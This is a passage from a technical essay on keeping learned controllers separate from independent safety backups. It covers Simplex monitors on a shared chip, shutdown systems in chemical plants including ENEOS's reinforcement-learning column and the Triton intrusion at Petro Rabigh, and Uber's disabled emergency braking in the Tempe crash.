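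Nesti and colleagues do not report how they divided the cache and memory bandwidth, or how the backup performs with the two defences switched off. In their timings, one step in the monitor took between 0.17 and 0.38 microseconds, even though it is a short calculation with the same arithmetic every time. Traffic from the other cores may explain the spread, but the core's own cache could also cause it.

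The backup had a lot of time to spare. The slowest times for the five measured steps on the Erika3 side add up to about 13 microseconds, or 0.3% of the 4 ms cycle. Interference would have to slow those steps about 300-fold to fill the cycle. An ordinary neural network is very unlikely to do that, but a program written to flood the memory system might come close on a chip without these defences.

### When the backup takes over

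The monitor reduces the state of the pendulum to one number,

xᵀPx

where x is the list of four angles and speeds, and P is a 4 × 4 matrix. The number is zero when the pole is upright and still with the arm at its reference position, and it grows as the pendulum moves away from that state. Nesti and colleagues chose P so that the backup should be able to recover from every state where the number is below 1. These states form an ellipsoid, the four-dimensional equivalent of an oval. The true set of recoverable states has an unknown and irregular shape, so the ellipsoid is a cautious estimate that should fit inside it.

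For example, if only the pole's angle mattered and the backup could recover from up to 10 degrees, the number would be (angle/10)². It would be 0.25 at 5 degrees and 1 at 10 degrees.

The neural network controls the motor while the number stays below 1. When the number reaches 1, the backup takes over and keeps control until the number falls below 0.1. Because the number grows with the square of the distance, 0.1 is a little under a third of the way to the boundary, or 3.2 degrees in the example. The gap between the two thresholds prevents control from switching rapidly between the two controllers. Rapid switching can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) prevent rapid switching in a delivery robot by making the backup keep control for a minimum time.

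Nesti and colleagues checked the ellipsoid by simulating many states on its boundary while varying the model of the pendulum by 5%. The backup recovered from every state they tried, but they note that this doesn't rule out a failure from a state between the sampled ones.

A more serious weakness is that the monitor checks where the pendulum is now, whereas Sha's rule checks where the next command would take it. Suppose the number is 0.98 and the neural network outputs a full-power command in the wrong direction. The monitor lets the command through because 0.98 is below 1. By the next cycle, the pendulum may have left both the ellipsoid and the larger region from which the backup can recover, in which case switching to the backup no longer helps.

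Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires predicting the state one step ahead. They left the prediction out because time and computing resources were tight and the ellipsoid was conservative, and they add that the problem never occurred in their experiments. The shortage of time and computing resources is hard to accept as a reason, because a simple prediction needs about as much arithmetic as the number itself, which never took more than 0.4 microseconds to calculate. The experiments are weak evidence because they mostly tested a working network, and the prediction is needed when the network fails. Jäger and colleagues do base their switching rule on the predicted state.

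The second reason could be enough if somebody did the calculation. Skipping the prediction is harmless if the margin between the ellipsoid and the true limit is greater than the furthest any single command can push the pendulum. The motor has a maximum power, so engineers could calculate that distance in advance, much as Purdue assumed that every control rod jumped to the top of its travel. If the margin were too small, they could have the backup take over at, say, 0.8 instead of 1, with no extra work for the chip.

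### The pendulum and rover experiments

The neural network controlling the pendulum was tiny, with one hidden layer of 128 units and 769 adjustable numbers. Nesti and colleagues trained it in simulation by an evolutionary method, using 250 generations of 50 networks each. They then connected it to the real pendulum. In the trial they describe, a push unbalanced the pole and the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control.

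They also measured the round-trip time to Linux and back, including the network's calculation. Over 10,000 samples, it ranged from 0.289 to 3.976 ms, so the longest round trip finished 0.024 ms before the end of the 4 ms period.

At 250 cycles per second, 10,000 cycles take only 40 seconds. If no answer is late in 10,000 independent trials, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 will be late, which still allows about one late answer every 13 seconds. Late answers shouldn't topple the pendulum, because the backup controller takes over when they occur, but they limit the network's usefulness. A larger network would need more time, or special hardware to speed it up.

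The second machine was a small four-wheeled rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. The safe side was connected to a laser scanner (LiDAR) and the motors, and the AI side to the camera and the internet. The two sides exchanged data through two memory buffers, and each side could write to only one. Ten times a second, the safe side reduced the scan to three distances (left, ahead and right) and passed them to the neural network, which returned a speed and a rate of turn.

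The backup limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost of three zones around an obstacle, and to 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the innermost zone, the rover stopped until a person reset it. Nesti and colleagues drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second to check that the zones left enough braking distance. They also threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the backup ordered a stop within a tenth of a second.

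In the last test, which the paper calls a simulated attack, a message from outside doubled the network's output, raising the rover's maximum speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved more and came closer to the walls. The backup slowed it several times, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

The experiment tested the switching but not the isolation. The team sent the doubled speed through a channel built for the purpose, and concedes that this "might not be a proper cyber-attack". They report no attempt to reach the backup's memory from the Linux side, flood the shared memory path or break the hypervisor. The claim that CLARE keeps the two sides apart therefore rests on its design. Three of the seven authors declare board seats, shares or jobs at Accelerat, the company that makes CLARE. Those ties don't make the claim wrong, but they are a good reason for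 an independent team to attack the isolation.

The rover's backup also depended on the AI in a way that no hypervisor could prevent. Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They justified this by noting that the network never commands more than 1 metre per second. The protection at the sides therefore relied partly on the untrusted network keeping to its normal speeds. The protection still worked at 2 metres per second, but the rover can go faster. A fixed speed limit on the safe side of the system would remove this dependence.

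Both sides also used the same laser scanner, so a wrong distance reading would affect both, as with the vessel's single probe. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one.

### The dispute over shared hardware

The main reasons to share a chip are size, weight and power. A second computer needs its own board, cables and battery power, which a small drone may not be able to carry. A hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware, as CLARE does, is also much smaller than Linux, so it gives an attacker less code to exploit. Communication between the two sides is fast as well. On the rover, more than 99% of test messages made the round trip within 10 microseconds. Nesti and colleagues have not yet measured how much power the partitioning itself uses.

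Extra engineering work offsets some of the saving. Each device on the rover had to belong to one side, so the team divided up the network and USB ports and adjusted the division as it learned how much each side needed. The safe side also had to run Linux and ROS 2, a large software framework for robots, because the ready-made software for the scanner and motors depended on them. Nesti and colleagues blame ROS 2's intricate code for occasional "unexpected behavior". Simplex relies on a backup simple enough to verify, and one that needs Linux and ROS 2 hardly meets that requirement. Both sides also ran the same version of Ubuntu Linux, so they could have shared its bugs.

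Even with a hypervisor, the network, the backup and the monitor share one chip, one power supply and one clock, so a single hardware fault can disable all three. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so its safety guarantee no longer holds if an operating-system fault crashes the backup or the monitor. CLARE prevents a Linux crash on the pendulum's AI side from taking down the backup or the monitor, but both sides depend on the hypervisor, and a bug in it could disable both.

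Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, took the backup off the shared processor. Their System-Level Simplex runs the backup and monitor on an FPGA and the complex controller on an ordinary microprocessor. It was designed to survive faults in the operating system and microprocessor as well as in the controller. They deliberately caused controller and operating-system faults in a pendulum system, which remained robust, and also applied the design to a pacemaker. The pendulum test is better evidence of isolation than the rover's doubled speed because it included faults in the operating system, which the earlier design had depended on.

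In *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012), the separate hardware is an FPGA that also measures how long the control program takes to run, and treats a deviation of as little as 0.6 microseconds as a sign of malware. The FPGA can still switch to the backup even if an intruder gains administrator rights on the main processor. The timing check would not work well for a neural network running under Linux, because the pendulum network's normal response times varied by more than 3 ms, several thousand times the 0.6-microsecond deviation.

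*Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) notes that System-Level Simplex, which puts the backup controller on separate hardware, is difficult to build on most commercial multicore chips. It proposes instead using one processor and restarting the whole system to clear faults. The machine must stay safe without control during the restart, which is easier for a slowly heating vessel than for a pendulum. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* suggests a compromise for machines that already have two control units. Each unit does its own job and also holds a fallback program for the other. In a prototype with a 4 ms control cycle, the working unit detected the other's failure, started the fallback and restored its data within 5 ms.

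An FPGA does not necessarily have its own power supply. The chip that Nesti and colleagues used contains an FPGA, which they needed only to read the pendulum's sensors. If the backup controller were moved into the FPGA, it would no longer depend on the operating system or much of the hypervisor, but it would still share the chip's power supply and silicon.

Whether one chip is enough probably depends most on what the machine does when the whole chip fails. The rover is safe when it stops, so a motor driver separate from the chip that brakes when commands stop arriving would cover a lost power supply, a stopped clock and most hypervisor crashes. Without such a driver, the motors might continue with the last command. A hardware timer generates the pendulum's motor signal, and such timers often keep running after the processor freezes. A drone in the air cannot make itself safe by switching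 off, so it needs separate backup hardware the most, but it also has the least capacity to carry it.

### Letting the backup use the AI's results

Even when there is plenty of room for strict separation, a backup that uses no information from the AI will often intervene when it doesn't need to. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, argue in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that the AI and the backup can exchange some information without weakening the backup's guarantee.

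Their starting point is an earlier design for automated cars, Perception Simplex. An AI drives the car, and a backup looks for obstacles in laser scans by plain geometry. The backup is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the method. Distant obstacles have to be taller, so the formula limits how far ahead the backup can reliably see, and therefore how fast the car may go if it must always be able to stop. When the AI misses an obstacle, the backup brakes to a full stop. It knows nothing about lanes, so it may also brake for a car parked in the next one.

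Synergistic Simplex gives the backup the AI's estimate of the lane boundaries. The backup brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for obstacles in adjacent lanes, and ignores all other obstacles. According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards for cars and aircraft forbid a backup from using unverified AI output like this.

The paper proposes a rule for when the backup may use one of the AI's functions. The rule relies on a diagram of these functions, with arrows showing where data flow. The backup may use a function if no path of arrows connects that function, in either direction, to the one the backup guards, here obstacle detection. It may not use anything that feeds into obstacle detection, such as a step that prepares the sensor data, because an error there could cause errors in both the AI and the backup.

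If obstacle detection alone fails, the backup still catches the error, exactly as before. The difference appears when lane detection fails too. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads directly to a dangerous decision, f₂ the probability that an uncorrected obstacle error does, and f₃ the probability that the lane error also misleads the backup. When both functions have failed, the probability of a dangerous decision is

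- f₁ with strict separation
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with cooperation
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no backup

With invented values of 0.2 for f₁ and 0.5 for the other two, these come to 20%, 40% and 60%. Cooperation would double the risk in this situation. Bansal and colleagues say that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection is wrong, and they compare relying on lane detection to relying on the brakes. That comparison seems too generous. A lane error could make the system place a real obstacle in the next lane, and the backup would then only release the throttle where the stricter design would have braked.

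Their rule also doesn't ensure that the two functions are independent, because neither can feed the other but both may rely on a common source. In their simulated car, lane and obstacle estimates come from a single AI model that reads camera and laser data. Glare or an unfamiliar road could make both estimates wrong at once, and the case in which cooperation does worse would then be more common than the diagram suggests.

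In simulation, Bansal and colleagues made the AI overlook an obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the AI alone crashed in all ten runs, while both backup designs stopped the car every time. With the obstacle beside the lane, the car never crashed, but it finished only one run in ten with the strictly separated backup, compared with seven in ten with the cooperative backup. There was no other traffic, and the analysis assumes that obstacles stand still, sensors work and lane detection is correct. The runs therefore show that the car gets stuck less often with the cooperative backup, but they do not measure the added risk from lane errors.

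The backup finds obstacles with its own geometric method and keeps its authority to brake. The AI can influence only how strongly the backup responds to an obstacle the backup has already found. This design protects the backup only from faulty data, so the backup still needs its own processor time and power.

Information can also flow from the backup to the AI. Before braking, the backup can identify an obstacle the AI has missed so that the AI can plan a new route. The backup checks the new plan and brakes if it isn't safe. In a separate simulation, this let the car complete 29 of 39 runs. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both directions in one system. This link seems much easier to justify than one from the AI to the backup, because the backup does not have to rely on anything the AI sends back. It must still leave enough time to brake if the new plan arrives late or fails the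 check.

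## Chemical plants: learned control beside a separate shutdown system

A chemical plant, unlike a drone, has room for a shutdown system with its own sensors, computers and cables. Many plants had such a system decades before anyone connected a learning program to a valve. An AI controller can therefore start with a strong backup already in place, as long as connecting it doesn't weaken the separation between the two systems.

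### Layers of protection

In a large plant, a distributed control system (DCS) handles everyday control. This network of computers reads the sensors and adjusts valves and pumps. If a tank fills too fast, the DCS closes the inlet valve a little. If the level keeps rising, an alarm sounds and an operator has some minutes to act. If the operator does nothing, the safety instrumented system closes a shut-off valve. The remaining protections are, in order, mechanical devices such as relief valves, equipment that limits the damage, and evacuation plans for the plant and its neighbours.

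Engineers call these layers of protection. IEC (2003) set out rules for them in the first edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508. Shutdown functions have a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. At level 1, a function may fail on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands, and each higher level is ten times stricter. IEC tells plants to avoid needing level 4 where they reasonably can, because that reliability is hard to achieve and maintain.

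A plant can claim much less risk reduction for its everyday control system, the DCS. Under the 2003 edition, the claimed factor must be below 10 unless the plant has built the DCS to the safety standard. The second edition, published in 2016, allows a factor of exactly 10. It is still current, since IEC (2026) included it, with a 2017 amendment, in the set of standards it released in February. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) explains that the second edition also lets a plant count the DCS as at most two layers of protection in any one accident sequence, or one layer if the DCS itself started the trouble. Two layers give a combined factor of at most 100, according to Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*.

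If an AI working through the DCS overfills a column, the trouble started in the DCS, so under these limits the plant can count only one further DCS layer, such as a high-level alarm, as protection. Most of the protection must therefore come from outside the DCS.

Like IEC 61508, the 2003 text requires an ordinary DCS to be separate from the shutdown system and independent of it, but only as far as needed to keep the DCS from compromising the shutdown functions. The two systems may exchange operating data and share a sensor or valve. If a failure of the shared device would both upset the process and weaken the shutdown function, the plant must first show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable. An example is a shared level gauge that sticks low, like the single probe on the heated vessel.

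Plant engineers must also look for shared causes of failure unrelated to electronics. IEC's example is a material that plugs both the relief valves and the shutdown system's sensors. A manual shutdown control, such as a push button, normally has to work without the shutdown computer. Equipment that does not go to a safe state when it loses power needs a backup supply and a way to detect the loss. After a shutdown, the system normally holds the safe state until someone resets it, so a controller cannot reopen a valve that the system closed.

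According to Derbyshire, the 2016 edition no longer requires each field device to have its own wiring to the shutdown computer. He expects this to have a negligible effect because engineers' reliability calculations never counted that wiring as a source of failure. That may be true of the calculated figures, but because they leave out wiring faults, they can't show whether the change makes those faults more common.

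### The column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, produces butadiene for synthetic rubber at its plant in Yokkaichi. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level, because fluctuations can spoil the product. The company also wants to heat the column with as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. A sudden change in the weather can upset the balance.

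Conventional automatic control had not solved this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. That detail comes from Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account of a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, sponsored the coverage.

A badly wrong liquid level can be dangerous as well as wasteful. In 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Its level gauge gave a false reading, and its separate high-level alarm did not sound. The resulting explosion killed 15 people.

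Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed the AI, a reinforcement-learning program called FKDPP, in 2018. It learned on a simulator of the plant rather than on the real column. Engineers then compared its choices with live data and with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. For about six months, operators read the AI's suggested valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The AI began moving the valves directly only after that.

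The first trial of direct control ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the column needed basically no human intervention and that all the product met its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it did things with the valves that they had not thought of.

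The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the AI. Over almost a year, the AI had handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and used 40% less steam than operators had needed to hold the level by hand. When Sakura spoke in 2026, it had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems with the model.

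The AI can move only the two valves, within rule-based limits, and keeps the level within about 5% of its target. Sakura's principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators can switch the AI off and return to ordinary DCS operation. The companies also planned how staff would respond to an AI malfunction.

In their written accounts, the companies mention safety instrumentation and emergency shutdown devices that work "in cooperation with" the DCS, but they do not say whether those devices have their own level sensor, valves, network or power supply. Yokogawa also relies on "interlocks", which it defines as mechanisms that prevent a start-up until certain conditions hold. Such a mechanism would not stop a column that is already running.

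It is also unclear which computer enforces the limits on the AI. If the limits run in the DCS, they should keep working if the AI program crashes. If they are part of the AI program, one bug could produce a bad command and remove the limit that should have blocked it. The companies do not say whether the shutdown system has had to act since 2022, which would be the most useful fact for judging the arrangement.

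The four-year record probably covers more than one version of the model, but Yokogawa's accounts seem to conflict. In 2023, Yokogawa announced that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. It later reported that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns.

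### What a shared fault does to the accident rate

Suppose an AI controller fails dangerously once every ten years, and the shutdown system fails on one demand in 100. If the failures are independent, the plant has one accident per 1,000 years.

Now suppose that 5% of the AI's failures also disable the shutdown system, perhaps because both read the same sensor. With λ for the AI's failure rate, c for the shared fraction and p for the chance that the shutdown system fails for its own reasons, the accident rate is

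λ(c + (1 − c)p)

For λ = 0.1 per year, c = 0.05 and p = 0.01, this comes to 0.00595 per year, or about six accidents per 1,000 years. The shared fraction serves much the same purpose here as β in the beta-factor model. The table gives accidents per 1,000 years for other values.

| Share of AI failures that also disable the shutdown system | Shutdown system fails 1 time in 100 | Shutdown system fails 1 time in 1,000 |
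|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10.1 |

If the share is 5%, installing a shutdown system ten times as reliable reduces accidents by only about 14%. Cutting the share to 1% while keeping the original shutdown system reduces them by two-thirds.

The 5% is invented, and a real plant would struggle to measure its own share. IEC's 2003 text warns that engineers may not be able to recognise common causes during the first hazard analysis, because the shutdown system is not yet fully designed, so they have to return to the question later. With a learned controller they probably have to do so more often, since every new data connection or retrained model can change the share.

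The ten-year figure also needs support, because the record at Yokkaichi is too short to confirm it. The figure is close to the eleven-year limit that IEC 61511, like IEC 61508, sets for an ordinary control system. If failures occur at random, four years without one give 95% confidence only that they happen less often than about once every 16 months. Confirming a rate below one in ten years would take about 30 years without a failure, and the count would have to restart if the model changed substantially.

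If the column's AI failed 0.75 times a year, even a fully independent shutdown system that fails on one demand in 100 would allow 7.5 accidents per 1,000 years. Nothing suggests that the AI is that unreliable, but a plant that cannot show how rarely its AI fails needs a shutdown system that is more reliable as well as separate.

### The shutdown system that intruders reached

In 2017 intruders got into the shutdown system of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The attack involved no AI, but it is strong evidence that a shutdown system needs separate communications as well as separate control logic, because this one had its own controllers and the intruders still reached them over the network.

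Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the events from public reports. By May 2017 the intruders had entered the company's office network through a poorly configured firewall. They moved from there into the plant's networks and reached a workstation that engineers used to program the shutdown controllers, Triconex units made by Schneider Electric. They then installed software that researchers later named Triton.

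Each controller has a physical key switch that must be in the "program" position before anyone can load new programs, even over the network. E&E News reported, from interviews and non-public documents, that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in this mode. Staff had left at least six that way.

On 2 June one controller unexpectedly shut down and halted the refinery. Schneider's specialists tested it on site and in a laboratory but found nothing very unusual. Engineers attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted after a week. The intruders kept their access for another two months.

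On 4 August six controllers started a safety shutdown. Control room staff saw nothing abnormal on their screens or in the plant. This time investigators found the malicious software. The refinery was down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue, but nobody reported physical damage.

A mistake by the intruders caused the shutdown in August. The controllers have redundant processors that check each other's programs, and one of these checks failed. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly that the controllers detected to bugs in Triton. The redundancy worked, but it would be unwise to count on it again, because the check might have passed if the intruders had loaded the same working program into every processor.

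The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute and unsealed an indictment of one of the institute's employees in March 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, Triton was designed to make the safety system unsafe while the system appeared to run normally, though no court has tested that allegation.

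A disabled shutdown system leads to an accident only if something upsets the process while the system is disabled. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) relayed a US agency's observation that a degraded safety system will not make a correctly working process misbehave. At Petro Rabigh, investigators concluded that the intruders had also breached the control system, so they might have been able to cause the upset too. Multiplying the probabilities of an upset and a shutdown failure would be meaningless against an intruder who could cause both.

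In a plant with an AI controller, an attacker who disables the shutdown system without being noticed might not need to cause the upset, because the AI's next ordinary mistake could be enough to cause an accident. In the worked example, the AI makes such a mistake once in ten years on average, so if the shutdown system were disabled for a year without anyone noticing, the chance of an accident would be roughly 10%.

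In June 2018, Schneider released a controller version that addressed the vulnerability, and it later tightened security. The FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in service and that someone could design a similar attack against other makes of controller. It advised plants to put shutdown systems on isolated networks and connect their engineering workstations to no other network. Programs that need readings from the shutdown system should get them through a one-way gateway, which does the same job as PUR-1's data diode. Staff should audit the keys, and operators' screens should show an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode.

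That alarm is cheap and probably one of the most useful items on the list, because it exposes a lapse that otherwise has no visible effect. The rules had started to change before the attack. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 required a security risk assessment of the shutdown system, although Derbyshire complained that it required plants to identify threats without adding matching requirements for the later stages of design and operation.

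### One network or two

Engineers disagree about how much of a shutdown system can safely share equipment with the DCS. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes four arrangements:

- In an air-gapped plant, the two systems share no networks, controllers or engineering tools, and often come from different suppliers.
- An interfaced plant adds a simple data link between them.
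- An integrated plant keeps separate controllers but puts them on a common network, sometimes with one engineering workstation for both.
- In a common architecture, one controller runs both control and shutdown programs.

The Association found that integrated systems were becoming more widespread, while common ones were still rare. It called the air gap a "legacy concept".

Suppliers have an interest in integration. ABB, which sells a controller that combines control and shutdown, says in its magazine that modern technology keeps the two functions separate even when they share processors. Prew's *Integrated but separate*, another article in the magazine, lists lifetime cost first among the advantages of integration.

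A better argument than cost for an integrated system is that its supplier has to look for weaknesses that the control and shutdown systems share, build in differences to counter them, and have an outside body certify the result. A plant that buys the two systems from different suppliers usually assumes that they share no weaknesses. The Association's comparison is fair, since two cabinets with different brand names may well contain the same processor or operating system.

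However, certification covers the product, not how a plant uses it. The same people may program and maintain both halves of an integrated system and repeat one misunderstanding in both. ARC Advisory Group's *Functional Safety* points out that operators find it difficult to identify the shared components without outside help, which makes it harder for them to check that they comply with the standards.

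Learned control strengthens the case for separate controllers. The Association notes that engineers change control software far more often than shutdown software. ENEOS staff are still refining a model that already works well, so engineers at a plant with an AI may make changes even more often. If control and shutdown share a computer, each change affects the computer that has to shut the plant down. With separate controllers, engineers can replace the model every month without touching the shutdown program.

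A shared network is easier to justify, because engineers have a well-developed method, called the black channel, for sending safety messages over equipment they do not trust. IEC 61784-3, a standard for industrial networks, sets out its principles. Designers make no assumptions about the cables, switches and software between two safety devices, so the devices themselves do all the checking.

For example, a level sensor might send a reading to the shutdown controller every 100 milliseconds. Each message carries the reading, a running number, the sensor's identity and a checksum, which is a number calculated from the rest of the message. If the network loses message 57, the controller sees 58 arrive after 56. If the network delays a message, a timer in the controller runs out. A message from the wrong device has the wrong identity. If interference changes the reading, the checksum no longer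 matches. A good 32-bit checksum misses only about one in four billion randomly damaged messages. When the controller detects an error it cannot tolerate, it closes the shut-off valve.

With this method, an AI program that floods the shared network can stop the plant but should not be able to endanger it. The protection works only if stopping is safe, so it does little for a backup that must keep a cooling pump running, unless the pump can start and run without the network.

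The black channel also protects only messages in transit, so it does not catch a reading that was already wrong when the sensor sent it. An ordinary checksum does not stop a forger, who can calculate a correct one for a false message. Message checks would not have stopped the attack on Petro Rabigh either, because the intruders changed the programs in the controllers. An integrated plant therefore also needs a barrier against reprogramming, such as a key switch, which works only if staff turn it back after use.

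The next edition of IEC 61508, the general standard, will include the black-channel approach, according to the consultancy Gofore (2025). Engineers have so far had to find it in separate standards. The change may make integrated systems easier to justify, but it does not address the objection about shared tools and staff.

### Advice on AI from the security agencies

In December 2025 the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The FBI, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK joined them.

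The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data to the AI, directly or through an intermediary, so that the AI has no standing connection into the plant. They recommend one-way transfer for data that must reach business networks. This suits an AI that predicts when a pump will need maintenance, because its advice can go to a person.

A strictly one-way link would not work for the column at Yokkaichi, because an AI that moves valves has to send commands back into the plant. The plant can instead run the AI inside its own network or pass the AI's commands through something that checks them, as the limits at Yokkaichi presumably do. The agencies also advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. At Yokkaichi, people monitor the AI and can stop it, but they no longer approve each valve movement.

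Every process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, and the agencies want plants to set thresholds for when this happens. Conventional automation never controlled the two valves at Yokkaichi well enough, so falling back probably means that operators again adjust them by hand every 15 minutes. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI can lose manual skills. After more than four years of AI control, some operators may never have run the column by hand for long, so the plant would need to give them practice.

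Fallback also cannot replace a shutdown system, because it returns the process to a controller that needs working sensors and valves, and because a person or monitoring system must first notice that the AI has failed.

The agencies say that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies are less strict about smaller predictive models. Their table of example uses includes local controllers that run these smaller models to help maintain "a known safe state", which is close to a safety function.

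In their guidance, the agencies recommend failsafe mechanisms and tell owners to add the AI's failures to their existing safety procedures. They do not require a separate shutdown system or say which sensors, controllers, networks or power supplies it may share with the AI. An owner could follow the advice on data flows and fallback and still have one level gauge supplying both the AI and the shutdown system. In a chemical plant, the process-industry standard IEC 61511 would require an analysis of that gauge, but the standard does not apply to dams or traffic systems, whose owners the agencies also address.

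## Automated cars: the Tempe crash and later backup braking, power and networks

ENEOS Materials kept its existing alarms and interlocks active when it gave an AI control of two valves, but Uber disabled the factory-fitted automatic emergency braking in its Volvo XC90 test cars whenever its self-driving software was driving. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

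### What Uber's software did

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at various moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's lane.

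The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so the software held back the brakes for one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the person in the driver's seat a chance to take over. By then, it could no longer avoid the crash within the braking limits Uber had set. In such cases, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

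Without the one-second delay, the car would have slowed by only about 8 mph before impact. Uber allowed the software to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. It also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² each second. At that rate, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained.

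Uber's backup was the person in the driver's seat, who was streaming a video on a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The autumn before, Uber had cut the crew in each test car from two people to one. People tend to stop closely watching a machine that nearly always works, so improving the AI can make a human backup less reliable.

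### Why the Volvo's own braking was off

Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for switching off the factory braking. One was that the Volvo's radar and the radars Uber had added used the same frequencies. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own signal, and another radar's signal can look like that echo. Uber had fitted eight radars around the car, so the AI's sensors might have caused false readings in the backup's sensors even if the two systems shared no wiring.

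The other reason was that the Volvo's brake module had no priority logic for deciding which command to follow if the factory system and Uber's software both commanded braking. One obvious rule is to follow the stronger command, much as the series wiring on the heated vessel lets either controller cut the heat. Unlike switching off a heater, though, braking hard in traffic can be dangerous, because the car behind may not stop in time. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber had recorded in autonomous mode before Tempe, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to needless braking, but they make Uber's worry about false alarms easier to understand.

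The factory braking still worked when a person drove the car, so the car lost a tested backup whenever unfinished software was driving. The NTSB concluded that Uber had switched the system off without replacing its "full capabilities", since Uber's own software braked less hard and would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. In each run, the system detected her at 50 metres and applied the brakes 1.4 seconds before the expected impact. The car missed her in 17 runs, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

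A rough calculation suggests that this is physically possible. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a stops in a distance of

v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 44 mph (19.7 metres per second) and braking at the 9 m/s² that police measured at the site stops in about 21 metres. A car 1.4 seconds away at that speed still has about 27 metres to go, which leaves some room for the brakes to build up pressure.

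However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The result also seems optimistic given the system's stated limits. The NTSB says the system could cut the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, so the car would still have been going roughly 15 mph at impact.

Physical tests are better evidence. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, drove the same model at the Tempe speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. In European crash-avoidance tests, another Volvo with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. The factory braking would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe, but 17 out of 20 is not the woman's chance of survival.

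### How Uber restored the backup

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, the Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system takes priority when both command emergency braking. Priority depends on the circumstances, but the NTSB does not describe the rule.

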